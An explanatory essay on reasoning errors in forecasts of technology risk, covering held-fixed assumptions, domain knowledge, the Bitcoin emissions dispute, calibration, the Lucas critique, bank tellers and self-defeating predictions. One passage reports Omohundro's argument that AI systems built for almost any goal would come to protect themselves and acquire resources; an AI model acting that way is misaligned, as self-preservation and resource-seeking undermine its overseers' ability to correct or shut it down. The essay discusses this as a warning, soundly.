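# Reasoning errors in forecasts of technology risk: interacting variables and missing domain knowledge

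## The two criticisms and the terms needed to state them

A forecast of technology risk is a claim about how likely a technology is to cause harm, how much harm, and when. People have made such forecasts about nuclear power, the internet, cryptocurrencies and artificial intelligence (AI), and governments and companies act on some of them. Because years often pass before anyone can compare a forecast with events, much of the argument is about the forecasters' reasoning. Two criticisms are common. The first is that forecasters imagine one variable changing while the rest of the world stays the same. The second is that they make forecasts in fields they know too little about to check their own premises.

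A forecast about Bitcoin contains both errors. Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a bank. A worldwide network of computers records payments, and the computers' owners, called miners, compete to solve a mathematical puzzle. The winner adds the next batch of payments (a "block") to the record and collects a reward. The computing uses a lot of electricity. Mora, Rollins and Taladay (2018), in *Bitcoin emissions alone could push global warming above 2°C*, estimated that Bitcoin caused 69 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2017. They assumed that Bitcoin would spread as 40 other technologies had, including dishwashers, credit cards and electric power, and multiplied the projected number of payments by the 2017 emissions per payment. On the median adoption curve, total emissions would take 16 years to reach the range likely to warm the planet by 2°C.

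In *Implausible projections overestimate near-term Bitcoin CO2 emissions*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the multiplication and found that it kept the efficiency of mining machines and the carbon content of electricity constant for a hundred years. Mora and colleagues had stated that they held the fuel mix fixed. They also wrote that high electricity costs would push manufacturers towards more efficient hardware, but they left that response out of the calculation. This is a held-fixed assumption, which treats other variables as constant while the variable of interest changes.

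In reality these were interacting variables, quantities that change one another, so that the effect of one depends on how the others respond. The International Energy Agency's commentary *Bitcoin energy use* describes some of the links. When the price of bitcoin rises, more computing power joins the network. The network then makes the puzzle harder, so that one block is still added every ten minutes, and miners move to more powerful and efficient machines. The first criticism is that anyone who lets one quantity grow in a forecast must also work out how the quantities tied to it will change.

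Some of the calculation's premises about mining were also false, which more attention to such links would not have corrected. Mora and colleagues assumed that future emissions would rise with the number of payments. But the energy needed to mine a block depends on the difficulty of the puzzle, which the number of payments in the block does not affect. Their 2017 figure also included machines that would have lost money. Houy (2019) found that only 12 of the 62 machine models behind it would have covered their electricity costs all year, and that miners using that mix would have lost at least 3 billion dollars. Excluding the loss-making machines lowered Houy's estimate of 2017 emissions from 69 to 15.5 million tonnes.

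Masanet and colleagues attribute the choice of machines to a "lack of understanding of current mining equipment and economics". In other words, the forecasters lacked domain knowledge, which here means knowing enough about how a field works to check the premises of a forecast about it. The second criticism is that forecasters without domain knowledge cannot tell which of their premises are false.

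### Four things people call a prediction

Mora and colleagues could fairly reply that they never predicted any of this. They wrote that they could not predict the fate of Bitcoin, and their claim was about what would follow if it spread like other technologies. The condition became less prominent as others reported the claim. The University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's press release, *Bitcoin can push global warming above 2°C in a couple decades* (2018), kept the "if" in its opening sentence but dropped it from the headline. The Independent's article, *Expanding Bitcoin use will push global warming above 2C in two decades*, replaced the paper's "could" with "will".

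The paper gave a conditional forecast, a statement of what will happen if a named condition holds. Readers of the headlines came away with something closer to an all-things-considered forecast, the probability a forecaster would bet on after accounting for every expected reaction.

Read as an all-things-considered forecast, the headline is on course to miss by a very wide margin. Masanet and colleagues calculated that payments would have grown 76-fold by 2023 on the slowest of the three adoption curves. At constant emissions per payment, that means roughly 5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues estimated the actual figure in mid-2024 at 39.8 million tonnes from a survey of mining firms, or 69.6 million by a method that relies on internet addresses. Preliminary Cambridge figures in The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin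 Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* put emissions 20% higher by December 2025. Electricity use grew 38% in the same period, so emissions per unit of electricity fell. These figures don't test the conditional forecast, because payments never followed the curve, so the case against it has to rest on its premises.

A warning is a conditional forecast of harm if nobody acts to prevent it. Suppose that an engineer tells a factory owner, "This boiler will burst within a year." She puts the chance of a burst at 80% if he leaves the worn safety valve in place and at 2% if he replaces it, and she thinks it 90% likely that he will replace it. Her all-things-considered probability is

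0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.098,

or about 10%. The owner replaces the valve and the boiler holds. As a warning, her sentence was true: with the old valve the boiler would probably have burst. As a forecast the same sentence was false, and she would never have bet on it. Her 80% and her 10% are both honest and do not conflict. The mistake comes in when somebody quotes the 80% as the chance of an explosion, and what Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, underestimating how much people will do to avoid a foreseen disaster, is one way of making it.

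A forecaster can also use the distinction as an excuse, claiming after a predicted disaster doesn't happen that the prediction was only a warning. The engineer is open to the same suspicion unless she stated the condition and both probabilities beforehand.

Finally, a scenario is a detailed account of one way that events could go. Its author may think it likely or may only want to explore its consequences, and readers often cannot tell which. The researcher Saffron Huang made this complaint about *AI 2027*, a narrative of AI development over a few years, in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, an interview with the technology magazine Reboot. She objected that its writers aimed for predictive accuracy and emphasized their forecasting credentials while presenting the research as a very specific narrative. She thought this would create an illusion, especially among people who had not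 thought much about AI.

The best-known classification of AI predictions cuts the field a little differently. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, count any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction and distinguish these types:

- Timelines and outcomes, such as Alan Turing's estimate of when a machine would pass for human in conversation.
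- Scenarios, by which they mean conditional claims: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. In the terms used here, that is a conditional forecast.
- Plans, which are conditional claims about success: someone who scans a human brain and simulates the scan on a computer will have built an AI.
- Issues and metastatements, meaning claims about obstacles or about AI in general.

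This scheme has no category for warnings, but one of the case studies suggests that it needs one. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems built for almost any goal, even playing chess, would come to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues classify this argument as a metastatement and distinguish two claims within it. They find strong evidence in Omohundro's paper for the weaker claim, that an AI design could end up behaving this way, but the stronger claim, that it very likely would, needs further assumptions. They conclude that the paper is much better as a warning than as a statement of what must happen.

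### Calibration, the Brier score and base rates

Nobody can score a forecast against its outcome unless the forecaster gave a number. Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes how Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts in the 1960s to convert phrases from intelligence reports into percentages. "Probable" could mean 30% to one reader and 80% to another, so an analyst who uses the word can claim to have been right whatever happens.

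When forecasts include numerical probabilities, we can check their calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match the frequency of events. A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, we learn very little about it from a single event that someone gave a 5% chance, whether or not the event happens. This is a problem for anyone forecasting a catastrophe that can happen only once.

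The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Because the gap is squared, confident errors are penalized heavily. In September 2022, Hickman, who also makes forecasts, gave a 72% chance that Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year, while the crowd on the same forecasting platform gave 94%. He kept the post, so her score was (0.72 − 1)² = 0.078 and the crowd's was (0.94 − 1)² = 0.004. Had he lost it, she would have scored 0.52 and the crowd 0.88.

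Calibration alone is a weak achievement, because a forecaster can get it just by using the base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a set of comparable past cases. For example, three forecasters assess 100 factory boilers of a kind that bursts at a rate of 10% a year, and 10 of them burst this year. Ann knows only the base rate. Ben inspects the valves and finds 20 worn and 80 sound; 8 of the boilers that burst are from the worn group and 2 are from the sound group. Carla sorts the boilers as Ben does but is far too confident in her forecasts.

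| | Worn valve (20 boilers, 8 burst) | Sound valve (80 boilers, 2 burst) | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 10% | Yes | 0.090 |
| Ben | 40% | 2.5% | Yes | 0.068 |
| Carla | 90% | 0% | No | 0.118 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, since she gave each of 100 boilers a 10% chance of bursting and 10 burst. But she can't help an owner who can afford to repair only 20 of them, because she gives every boiler the same number. Ben is equally well calibrated and can tell the owner which boilers to repair, so his Brier score is better than Ann's. Carla knows as much about valves as Ben does, yet she scores worse than Ann. A forecaster can know which cases are dangerous without knowing how dangerous they are, or vice versa, and a failure in either worsens the Brier score.

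Boilers are an easy case because there are many similar ones. For a new technology, somebody has to choose the comparable cases, and that choice may determine the answer. Mora and colleagues chose 40 household and industrial technologies to compare with Bitcoin. Masanet and colleagues objected that the usefulness of these technologies bore little resemblance to Bitcoin's, and that nobody had explained why the comparison was valid.

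### Forecasters and their methods

A domain expert is a person with research or working experience in the field a question is about, so the same person can be an expert on one question and not on another. Armstrong and colleagues treat the inventor and computer engineer Ray Kurzweil as an expert on AI but not on evolution or cosmology, though he wrote about all three in one book. They allow that a non-expert can produce a good model or a convincing argument, but they hold that the forecast then depends entirely on the argument, because the non-expert has no trained judgement to compensate for a weak premise.

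A superforecaster is a generalist with a top measured record on short-range forecasting questions. The title comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran as part of its ACE programme, and it went to participants who placed in the top 2%. A person can be both a domain expert and a superforecaster. Marc Koehler, for example, spent years as an American diplomat working on China before he became a superforecaster. Whether domain experts forecast more accurately than other people has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

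Armstrong and colleagues list six ways people arrive at a prediction: causal models, non-causal models, the outside view, philosophical arguments, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Taking the outside view means grouping a case with others thought to be similar and expecting it to turn out as they did. Base rates are the numerical form of this method. Most predictions mix several methods. For example, the Bitcoin paper took an outside view based on 40 technologies and fitted a non-causal curve to their adoption.

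The difference between causal and non-causal models matters most for the first criticism. In a causal model, the forecaster specifies what causes what, so changing the starting facts changes the conclusion. Trend extrapolation continues a measured trend without modelling its causes. The standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extrapolation can work even when nobody understands the causes, and Moore's law held for decades. But the forecaster assumes that all the conditions behind the trend will persist, usually without listing them.

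Armstrong and colleagues propose looking for such conditions by imagining that history had gone somewhat differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law does well in this exercise as long as technological civilisation survives, though it arguably also needs a free market. If so, the exercise has revealed a hidden assumption.

Even a correct extrapolation of one variable can lead to a bad forecast of another. The IEA cites a 1999 *Forbes* article predicting that the internet economy would use half of the grid's electricity within a decade. Internet services did grow exponentially, but their electricity use did not, largely because computing and data transmission became much more efficient.

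### Why the two criticisms are separate

The two criticisms are different, because a person can know a field well and still not foresee what else will change. Armstrong and colleagues quote a remark that they attribute to a Boeing engineer about the 247, an airliner that held ten people: "There will never be a bigger plane built." If he said it, he did not lack knowledge of aircraft. He more likely pictured a bigger plane with the engines, materials and passenger numbers of his own day.

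Kurzweil's "Law of Time and Chaos" errs in the opposite way, by including many interactions but getting them wrong. He tied the pace of biological evolution, technology and computing together in a single causal account, rather than holding the world fixed. Armstrong and colleagues searched for an evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who agreed with him and found none. They also point out that a meteor strike could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, which is hard to reconcile with any law that fixes its timing.

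The two errors also require different corrections, as the Bitcoin case shows. Masanet and colleagues first removed from the calculation the machines that would have run at a loss, which required knowledge of mining. They then let the carbon content of electricity change over the years, which required only published energy outlooks and the decision to use them. Each step lowered the projected emissions, but in their view neither made the projection sound, because it was still based on the number of payments.

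## Why holding other variables fixed distorts a forecast

A little calculus makes the first criticism exact. Let N be the number of times people use a technology in a year and r the average harm per use, so that the yearly harm is

H = N × r.

If r itself depends on N, the effect of additional use is

dH/dN = r + N × dr/dN.

The first term is the harm from the extra uses at today's rate. The second is the change in the rate multiplied by all uses, old and new. A forecaster who treats r as constant sets the second term to zero.

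Suppose, using invented numbers, that delivery drones make 1 million flights a year and one flight in 100,000 injures somebody on the ground, so there are 10 injuries a year. If flights grow tenfold, a forecaster who holds the injury rate fixed will predict 10 million × 1/100,000 = 100 injuries. But the rate may fall as flights increase, because operators gain experience and manufacturers can afford better parachutes. If the rate is proportional to N^(−0.4), where N is the number of flights, it falls to 10^(−0.4), or about 0.4, of its original value, and there are about 40 injuries. The rate may instead rise, because drones collide in crowded air and new firms hire careless pilots. If it is proportional to N^0.3, it roughly doubles, and there are about 200 injuries.

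So the fixed forecast is 2.5 times too high in one case and half what it should be in the other. Letting the other variables change can therefore raise the estimated danger as well as lower it, though people who criticize alarming forecasts for holding variables fixed often assume the correction can only lower the estimate.

The size of the error depends on how much N changes. If flights grow by only 10%, the fixed forecast is 11 injuries, compared with 10.6 with the falling rate and 11.3 with the rising one. Nobody could tell these forecasts apart using one year's accident statistics. The slowest curve in the Bitcoin projection had payments growing 76-fold by 2023. With that much growth, an exponent of −0.4 would make a fixed forecast almost six times too high.

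The rate can also change for reasons unrelated to N. Power companies, for example, would have built some cleaner plants even without bitcoin mining. A forecaster who holds the carbon content of electricity constant ignores these changes too, but to correct for them she needs a forecast of r itself, rather than the evidence of how r reacts to N that she would need to correct for a response.

### When holding things fixed is legitimate

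To test whether a new rotor blade makes drones quieter, an engineer flies two drones that differ only in their blades, in the same wind. She holds everything else constant to isolate the effect of the blade. A forecaster can do the same over a short horizon without much harm. For example, an insurer pricing next month's drone flights can use this month's injury rate.

The fixed calculation also helps separate causes. In the case where the rate rises, injuries go from 10 to 200. Growth in flights at the old rate accounts for 90 of the additional injuries, and the rising rate accounts for the other 100. This would be useful to a regulator, since limiting flights addresses the first cause and training pilots addresses the second.

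"100 injuries if flights stay as dangerous as they are now" is a good conditional forecast, as long as nobody omits the condition.

### The Lucas critique

The best-known rigorous form of the objection comes from economics. In 1976 Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the way economists used statistical models of the whole economy to advise governments. Those models had the form

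y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, and ε stands for random shocks. θ is a list of fixed numbers, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. Economists estimated θ from past data. To compare two policies, they put each into x, ran the model forward with the same θ, and compared the results. Lucas's argument against this runs as follows:

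1. The numbers in θ summarize people's decisions about how much to consume, invest, produce and so on.
2. People base these decisions partly on what they expect of future incomes, prices and taxes.
3. Policy affects future incomes, prices and taxes. When people learn that the government is following a new policy, they revise their expectations and decide differently.
4. So θ changes with policy. Lucas writes it as θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that the government follows.
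5. A simulation with the new policy and the old θ therefore describes an economy in which people go on behaving as they did under the old policy. However well the model fitted the past, economists cannot use it to rank the policies.

One of his examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm deduct part of the price of new equipment from its tax bill. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much such tax changes raise investment, implicitly assuming that firms expect any change to last. But a government that uses the credit to fight a recession means it to be temporary. A permanent credit somewhat lowers a firm's yearly cost of owning a machine. If the credit is temporary, the firm can buy at a discount a machine that will be worth the full price next year, so it gains nearly the whole discount at once and has a strong reason to buy before the credit ends.

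Lucas calculated how strong. Let c be the firm's yearly cost of capital, d the yearly depreciation of the machine, and q the probability that a credit now absent will be available next year. For a credit that lasts one year at a time, the effect of switching it on, relative to the effect of a permanent credit, is

[1 + c + q(1 − d)] / (c + d).

Lucas took 14% for c and 15% for d. If the credit stays off for five years on average, q is 1/5 and the ratio is 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5. If the credit comes and goes almost every year, the ratio is about 7. Lucas expected a lower figure from a model in which firms need time to adjust, but he still thought the true stimulus might well be several times the published estimate. In this case, holding behaviour fixed made the forecast too low. In another example, about household spending, he showed that the forecast effect can be larger or smaller than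 the true one.

His third example had a bearing on how governments treated inflation. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some concluded that permanently higher inflation would buy permanently lower unemployment. In Lucas's account, a seller who sees the price of her product rise cannot tell at once whether it has risen relative to other prices or whether all prices are going up. She produces somewhat more in case it is the former. Added up over all sellers, this gives

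output = normal output + s × (actual inflation − expected inflation),

where s is the strength of the response. While average inflation stays the same, expected inflation is constant, and a statistician will find a stable relation between higher inflation and higher output. Suppose that the government now raises inflation for good. People come to expect the higher rate, the difference in the brackets averages zero, and output returns to normal. The statistician's mistake was to hold expected inflation fixed while actual inflation changed.

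Lucas praised the models' short-run accuracy and explained it by the fact that forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors. Frequent refitting keeps up with behaviour that shifts slowly. He concluded that his objection seldom matters for forecasts a few quarters ahead but is fundamental for comparing policies. It can matter even for short-run forecasts, because people may respond at once to an announced temporary tax.

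How much behaviour shifts in a particular case is an empirical question. Keynesian economists later questioned whether the Lucas critique explained the rise of both unemployment and inflation in the 1970s, and they tried to test whether behaviour had changed with policy.

The remedy is also hard to apply. Lucas thought that outsiders could predict people's responses only when the outsiders and those people had the same understanding of what was coming. He doubted that anyone could recover what firms had believed about the 1962 tax credit, because it was new. Forecasters of a new technology often have the same problem, with good reason to expect behaviour to change but no past data on how.

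### Brooks's "Hollywood scenarios"

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) makes a similar complaint less formally. He calls a forecast a "Hollywood scenario" if it adds one new thing to today's world and leaves everything else the same. This makes less sense for an invention than for aliens who arrive without warning, since many technologies develop at the same time. In *Bicentennial Man*, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man reading a printed newspaper. In *Blade Runner*, a detective uses a coin-operated pay phone to call a robot that is almost indistinguishable from a human being.

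When Brooks ran a large laboratory at MIT, he used to show sponsors how much music storage a $400 iPod offered. It was 10 gigabytes in 2003 and doubled every year, to 160 in 2007. Another decade of doubling would have brought it to 160,000 gigabytes, but the largest iPhone in 2017 had 256. Storage stopped doubling once the device could hold any reasonable person's whole music collection, because customers no longer wanted more. The extrapolation had assumed that demand for more storage would stay constant as storage grew.

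In Econlib's interview *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brooks objected to people who pictured driverless cars as direct replacements for cars with drivers. He asked whether a 12-year-old sent alone to soccer practice may give the car instructions if it gets stuck, and if so, whether the child is driving. Removing the driver also removes the adult in charge, so laws and habits built around that adult have to change as well.

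Brooks directs the argument mainly at people who fear that a superintelligent machine will try to get rid of humanity. Long before such a machine, he writes, there will be somewhat less intelligent and belligerent ones, and before those, grumpy or annoying ones. He argues that people will adapt both the world and the machines along the way, so the dangerous machine will not come as a surprise.

Brooks argues convincingly that a forecast that puts a superintelligence in the offices and power grids of 2017 describes a world that will never exist. But it doesn't follow that the real world will be safer than the imagined one. By the time very capable machines exist, people may have years of practice in controlling weaker ones, but they may also have given those weaker machines a great deal of work that nobody remembers how to do. Brooks's reassurance holds only if machines become dangerous gradually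 and visibly, and the examples of the newspaper and the pay phone are no evidence that they will.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

In 2011 President Obama mentioned cash machines as an example of technology taking over people's work, saying that people now use the machine instead of going to a teller (quoted in Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers*, 2015). James Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015) found that teller jobs in the United States did not decline as banks installed the machines, even though a decline seems the obvious result. According to Econlife (2015), the number of machines rose from 60,000 in 1985 to 352,000 in 2002, while the number of tellers grew somewhat, to 527,000.

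The number of teller jobs is the number of branches multiplied by the number of tellers per branch, which has the same form as H = N × r. Bessen reports that the number of tellers needed to run a branch in the average urban market fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The table shows the arithmetic for urban tellers, with 1988 set at 100.

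| | Tellers per branch | Branches | Teller jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast in which nothing changes | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Forecast in which machines replace tellers and branches stay fixed | 65 | 100 | 65 |
| Bessen's figures for 2004 | 65 | 143 | 93 |

The work also changed, as handling cash mattered less and banks came to value tellers who knew their customers and could sell them other services. Bessen describes a similar and far larger response in weaving. During the 19th century, power looms eliminated 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, but cloth became cheaper and people bought so much more of it that the number of factory weaving jobs grew. With 2% of the labour per yard, that can happen only if the amount of cloth grows more than fiftyfold.

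The cash machine made bank branches cheaper, but this explains only part of the 43% increase in branches. Bessen, quoted in the Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, says that banks wanted more branches partly because of deregulation, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. A forecaster who attributes the whole increase to cheaper branches will expect too much from the next labour-saving machine.

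Teller jobs did fall later. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the decline since 2010 at nearly 30%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' job outlook, *Tellers*, counts 339,200 teller jobs in 2025 and projects 294,500 for 2035, a further fall of 13%. The Bureau explains that branch growth used to create these jobs, but customers who deposit cheques by phone visit less often, and the number of branches is shrinking. Researchers at the Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, used mobile phone data to track branch visits. They found that visits dropped steeply between 2019 and 2021, most of all in areas with financially sophisticated residents, and that branch closures then spiked.

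People have drawn the wrong lesson from bank tellers twice. The first group assumed that the number of branches would stay the same while machines took over the work inside them. The second group concluded from Bessen's figures that automation does not threaten jobs, which assumed that banks would keep opening branches. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, compared AI's effect on jobs with the cash machine's, but he also noted that mobile banking later ended three decades of broadly stable teller employment.

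### Why people make the error

Psychologists call one possible explanation focalism. For predictions about one's own feelings, Wilson and Gilbert (2005) define it as overestimating how much one will think about a future event and underestimating how much other events will matter. A football fan imagining how she will feel after her team wins an important game thinks about the game and overlooks the deadline at work, the car that needs fixing and the old friends coming to visit.

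*Focalism* (Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues, 2000) reports five studies that tested the idea. In the first three, college football fans predicted how long the result of a game would affect their happiness. Fans generally expect the effect to last longer than it does. If they make this mistake because they think only of the game, reminding them of the rest of their lives should reduce it. The researchers had some fans first consider how much time they would spend on other activities, and those fans overpredicted less. The last two studies tested rival explanations, and the results favoured the view that people moderate their forecasts because they realize other events will take their minds off the game.

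According to Hoerger's summary of the research in *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors*, people correctly predict whether an event will please or upset them, but they are bad at predicting how strongly and for how long. The fixed forecast in the drone example had a similar error, since it got the direction right but the size wrong. People can also wrongly hold their own tastes fixed. The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists this error as projection bias, which means exaggerating how closely one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones.

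All of this concerns people's forecasts of their own feelings, and it applies only by analogy to a researcher projecting emissions or accidents. Inattention also can't explain every case. Mora and colleagues mentioned the more efficient mining hardware that they left out of their calculation, perhaps because they had no number for it that they trusted. Lacking a reliable number is a better reason for an omission than forgetting, and it is the basis of the main objection to the first criticism.

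### What it costs to include an interaction

Forecasters have to estimate every response they include, and each estimate will be off by some amount. If an estimate is far enough off, the forecast would have been more accurate without that response.

In the drone example, whether estimating the response improves the forecast depends on how precise the estimate is. Suppose the true exponent is −0.4, so there will be 40 injuries, but the forecaster doesn't know this. If she ignores the response, she forecasts 100. If she instead estimates the exponent, perhaps from the history of helicopters, and her estimate is unbiased with a standard error (roughly its typical miss) of 0.2, her forecast will usually land between 25 and 63, which is a clear improvement. With a standard error of 0.6, it will usually land between 10 and 158. Near either end of that range, her forecast is off by a larger factor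 than if she had ignored the response.

Including an unbiased estimate of a response reduces the average squared error of a forecast's logarithm only if the response is larger than the estimate's standard error. Errors also accumulate across responses, so four responses, each with an independent standard error of 0.3 in its exponent, have a combined standard error of 0.6.

Including some of the interactions can also be worse than including none. In the teller table, the forecaster who assumed no change missed the 2004 figure by 7 points. The one who correctly predicted the fall in tellers per branch, but left out the growth in the number of branches, missed it by 28 points because the two changes nearly cancelled.

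Some evidence from forecasting practice supports the objection. Lucas cites work by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, who tested a method that lets a model's parameters drift and gives recent observations the most weight. The method includes no explanation of why the parameters drift, yet on artificial data and real economic series, its short-term forecasts did well against even fairly sophisticated models with fixed parameters. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong went further in a 2015 review of studies comparing simple and complex forecasting methods. They concluded that complexity does not improve accuracy and tends to reduce it.

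But Green and Armstrong called a method simple if the people using the forecast can easily understand it, and a drone forecast with a single exponent meets that definition. Their conclusion is therefore a reason to distrust models with dozens of estimated links. It is also relevant to cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how each of many events would change the chances of the others. The conclusion doesn't justify ignoring how the one or two most important quantities will respond.

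Simple methods that follow the recent past also have a weakness, which Lucas identified. They work while behaviour drifts slowly. Over longer periods, or after a change that people know about and plan around, the drift has causes, and a forecaster who ignores these causes should expect large, unpredictable errors.

Modelling an interaction is therefore worthwhile when the main variable will change by a large factor and there is enough evidence to estimate the response with an error smaller than the response itself. The Bitcoin projection met both criteria, at least for the carbon content of electricity. The case for modelling is stronger still if the forecast will guide a decision that changes how people behave, as people do when they hear about a danger, because the past data come from different conditions.

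A forecaster often knows the direction of a response but has only a vague idea of its size. She can then give the figure calculated with other variables held fixed, state that assumption, and say whether she expects the true number to be higher or lower. For example, "100 injuries at today's rate, and probably fewer" is less precise than a forecast of 40, but more honest if she more or less guessed the exponent used to calculate the 40.

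## How people's reactions change the outcome being forecast

When a forecast is about harm, the response a forecaster most needs to estimate is what people will do to avoid it. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters tend to underestimate this response. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who predict disasters often assume that nobody will do much to prevent them, as if everyone were sleepwalking.
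2. In several famous cases people did act. Schubert lists Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, predictions of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and the year 2000 computer problem. He thinks that in most or all of these cases a catastrophe could have happened if people had not worked hard to prevent it.
3. So predictions of disaster are too pessimistic on average, if we read them as what the forecaster would bet on.
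4. Since the bias seems common, it would be unsurprising if people who study threats to humanity's survival had it too.
5. That is a reason to worry somewhat less about those threats.

Schubert gives two causes. Continuing a trend is easier than working out how people will try to stop it, and people switch between warnings and forecasts without noticing. They may even have a motive for doing so. A flat prediction of disaster alarms more people than a warning about what happens "if no action is taken", because everyone knows that somebody will act.

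A forecaster who merely extrapolates believes the wrong probability herself, while one who states a warning as a forecast may know the right probability and mislead only her audience. To tell which happened, we would have to ask how she would have bet.

Either error can be large. The engineer in the boiler example thought it 90% likely that the owner would replace the valve, which put the chance of a burst at about 10%. If she had thought replacement only 50% likely, her estimate would have been 41%. If she had been too confident in the owner and thought it 99% likely, her estimate would have been less than 3%.

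Schubert cautions that the bias is one consideration among several, and that stronger ones may support the opposite conclusion. People who have thought about existential risk for years may have overcome the bias or overcorrected for it. He also warns against cutting back on prevention, since an optimistic forecast can defeat itself too if people relax on hearing it. His claim is therefore much weaker than the cartoonist Scott Adams's "Law of Slow Moving Disasters", which holds that humanity always avoids a slow disaster it can see coming.

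### When publishing a forecast changes the risk

Publishing a self-defeating forecast makes the predicted event less likely. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such effects made accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year proved that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it.

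Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give a simple version of the proof in *Performative Prediction*. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster announces p, with both numbers between 0 and 1. A public forecast is correct if R(p) = p. On a square graph with the announcement along the bottom and the outcome up the side, the correct forecasts are the points where the curve of R meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner. R is continuous if a tiny change in the announcement never makes the outcome jump. A continuous curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must meet the diagonal somewhere, so a correct forecast exists if R is continuous.

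For example, suppose that a dam has a 40% chance of failing this year if its owners hear nothing to worry them. The higher the risk p that an inspector announces, the more they spend on repairs, so that the true risk is

R(p) = 0.4 − 0.5p.

If she announces 40%, the owners' repairs cut the risk to 20%. If she announces 20%, they do less and the risk is 30%. Her announcement matches the resulting risk when p = 0.4 − 0.5p, so p = 0.4/1.5, or about 27%. This is her all-things-considered forecast, while 40% belongs in a warning about what happens if the owners do nothing.

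She could also find the answer by trial and error. If she started at 40% and always announced the risk that her last figure produced, she would go to 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, halving her error each time. This works because the owners' reaction is mild. If they reacted three times as strongly, with a true risk of 0.65 − 1.5p, the consistent forecast would be 26%, but an inspector who started at 30% would go to 20%, then 35%, then 12.5%, moving further away each time.

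Sometimes the inspector cannot announce a correct forecast even when he knows exactly how the owners will react. Suppose the law requires the owners to repair the dam only if the announced risk exceeds 30%, and the repair would cut the true risk from 40% to 10%. If he announces 30% or less, the figure is too low, because the owners do nothing and the risk stays at 40%. If he announces more than 30%, the owners repair the dam and the risk falls to 10%, so the figure is too high.

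A reader of the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* replied that jumps like this are unusual, and that a consistent forecast should normally exist for quantities such as degrees of warming. When many people react at different thresholds, they can indeed smooth out a jump. If the risk falls steadily from 40% to 10% as the announced figure rises from 25% to 35%, the consistent forecast is 28.75%. But the inspector has to announce almost exactly that figure, because announcing 27% produces a risk of 34%, and announcing 30% produces a risk of 25%.

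The forecaster also has to know the reaction in advance. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster needs to know how far people will believe the announcement, and so might never discover the correct forecast even though it exists. If the owners in the first example take the inspector half as seriously, so that the risk is 0.4 − 0.25p, the correct forecast becomes 32%. In richer models, a correct forecast may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct public prediction unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

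Forecasters can get around the problem of jumps by randomizing, but their forecasts can still be badly wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learning procedure can find calibrated forecasts however abruptly people react. Suppose an inspector of many dams under the 30% law announces 30% for two-thirds of them and 31% for the rest. In the first group 40% fail, and in the second 10% fail, so about 30% fail overall. Anyone who checks all her forecasts of "about 30%" together will find them well calibrated, though each was badly wrong. Perdomo warns more generally that a forecaster can achieve this kind of calibration while explaining none of the variation in outcomes. The procedure also needs repeated trials to learn from, which a catastrophe that can happen only once doesn't provide.

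Rewarding forecasters for accuracy may not lead them to report consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when a forecast affects the outcome, the consistent forecast generally doesn't have the best expected score. In the first dam example, an inspector who announces the consistent 26.7% has an expected Brier score of 0.196. If she exaggerates the risk and announces 32.5%, the owners do more repairs and the true risk falls to about 24%. Her expected score improves to 0.189 because rarer failures are easier to predict.

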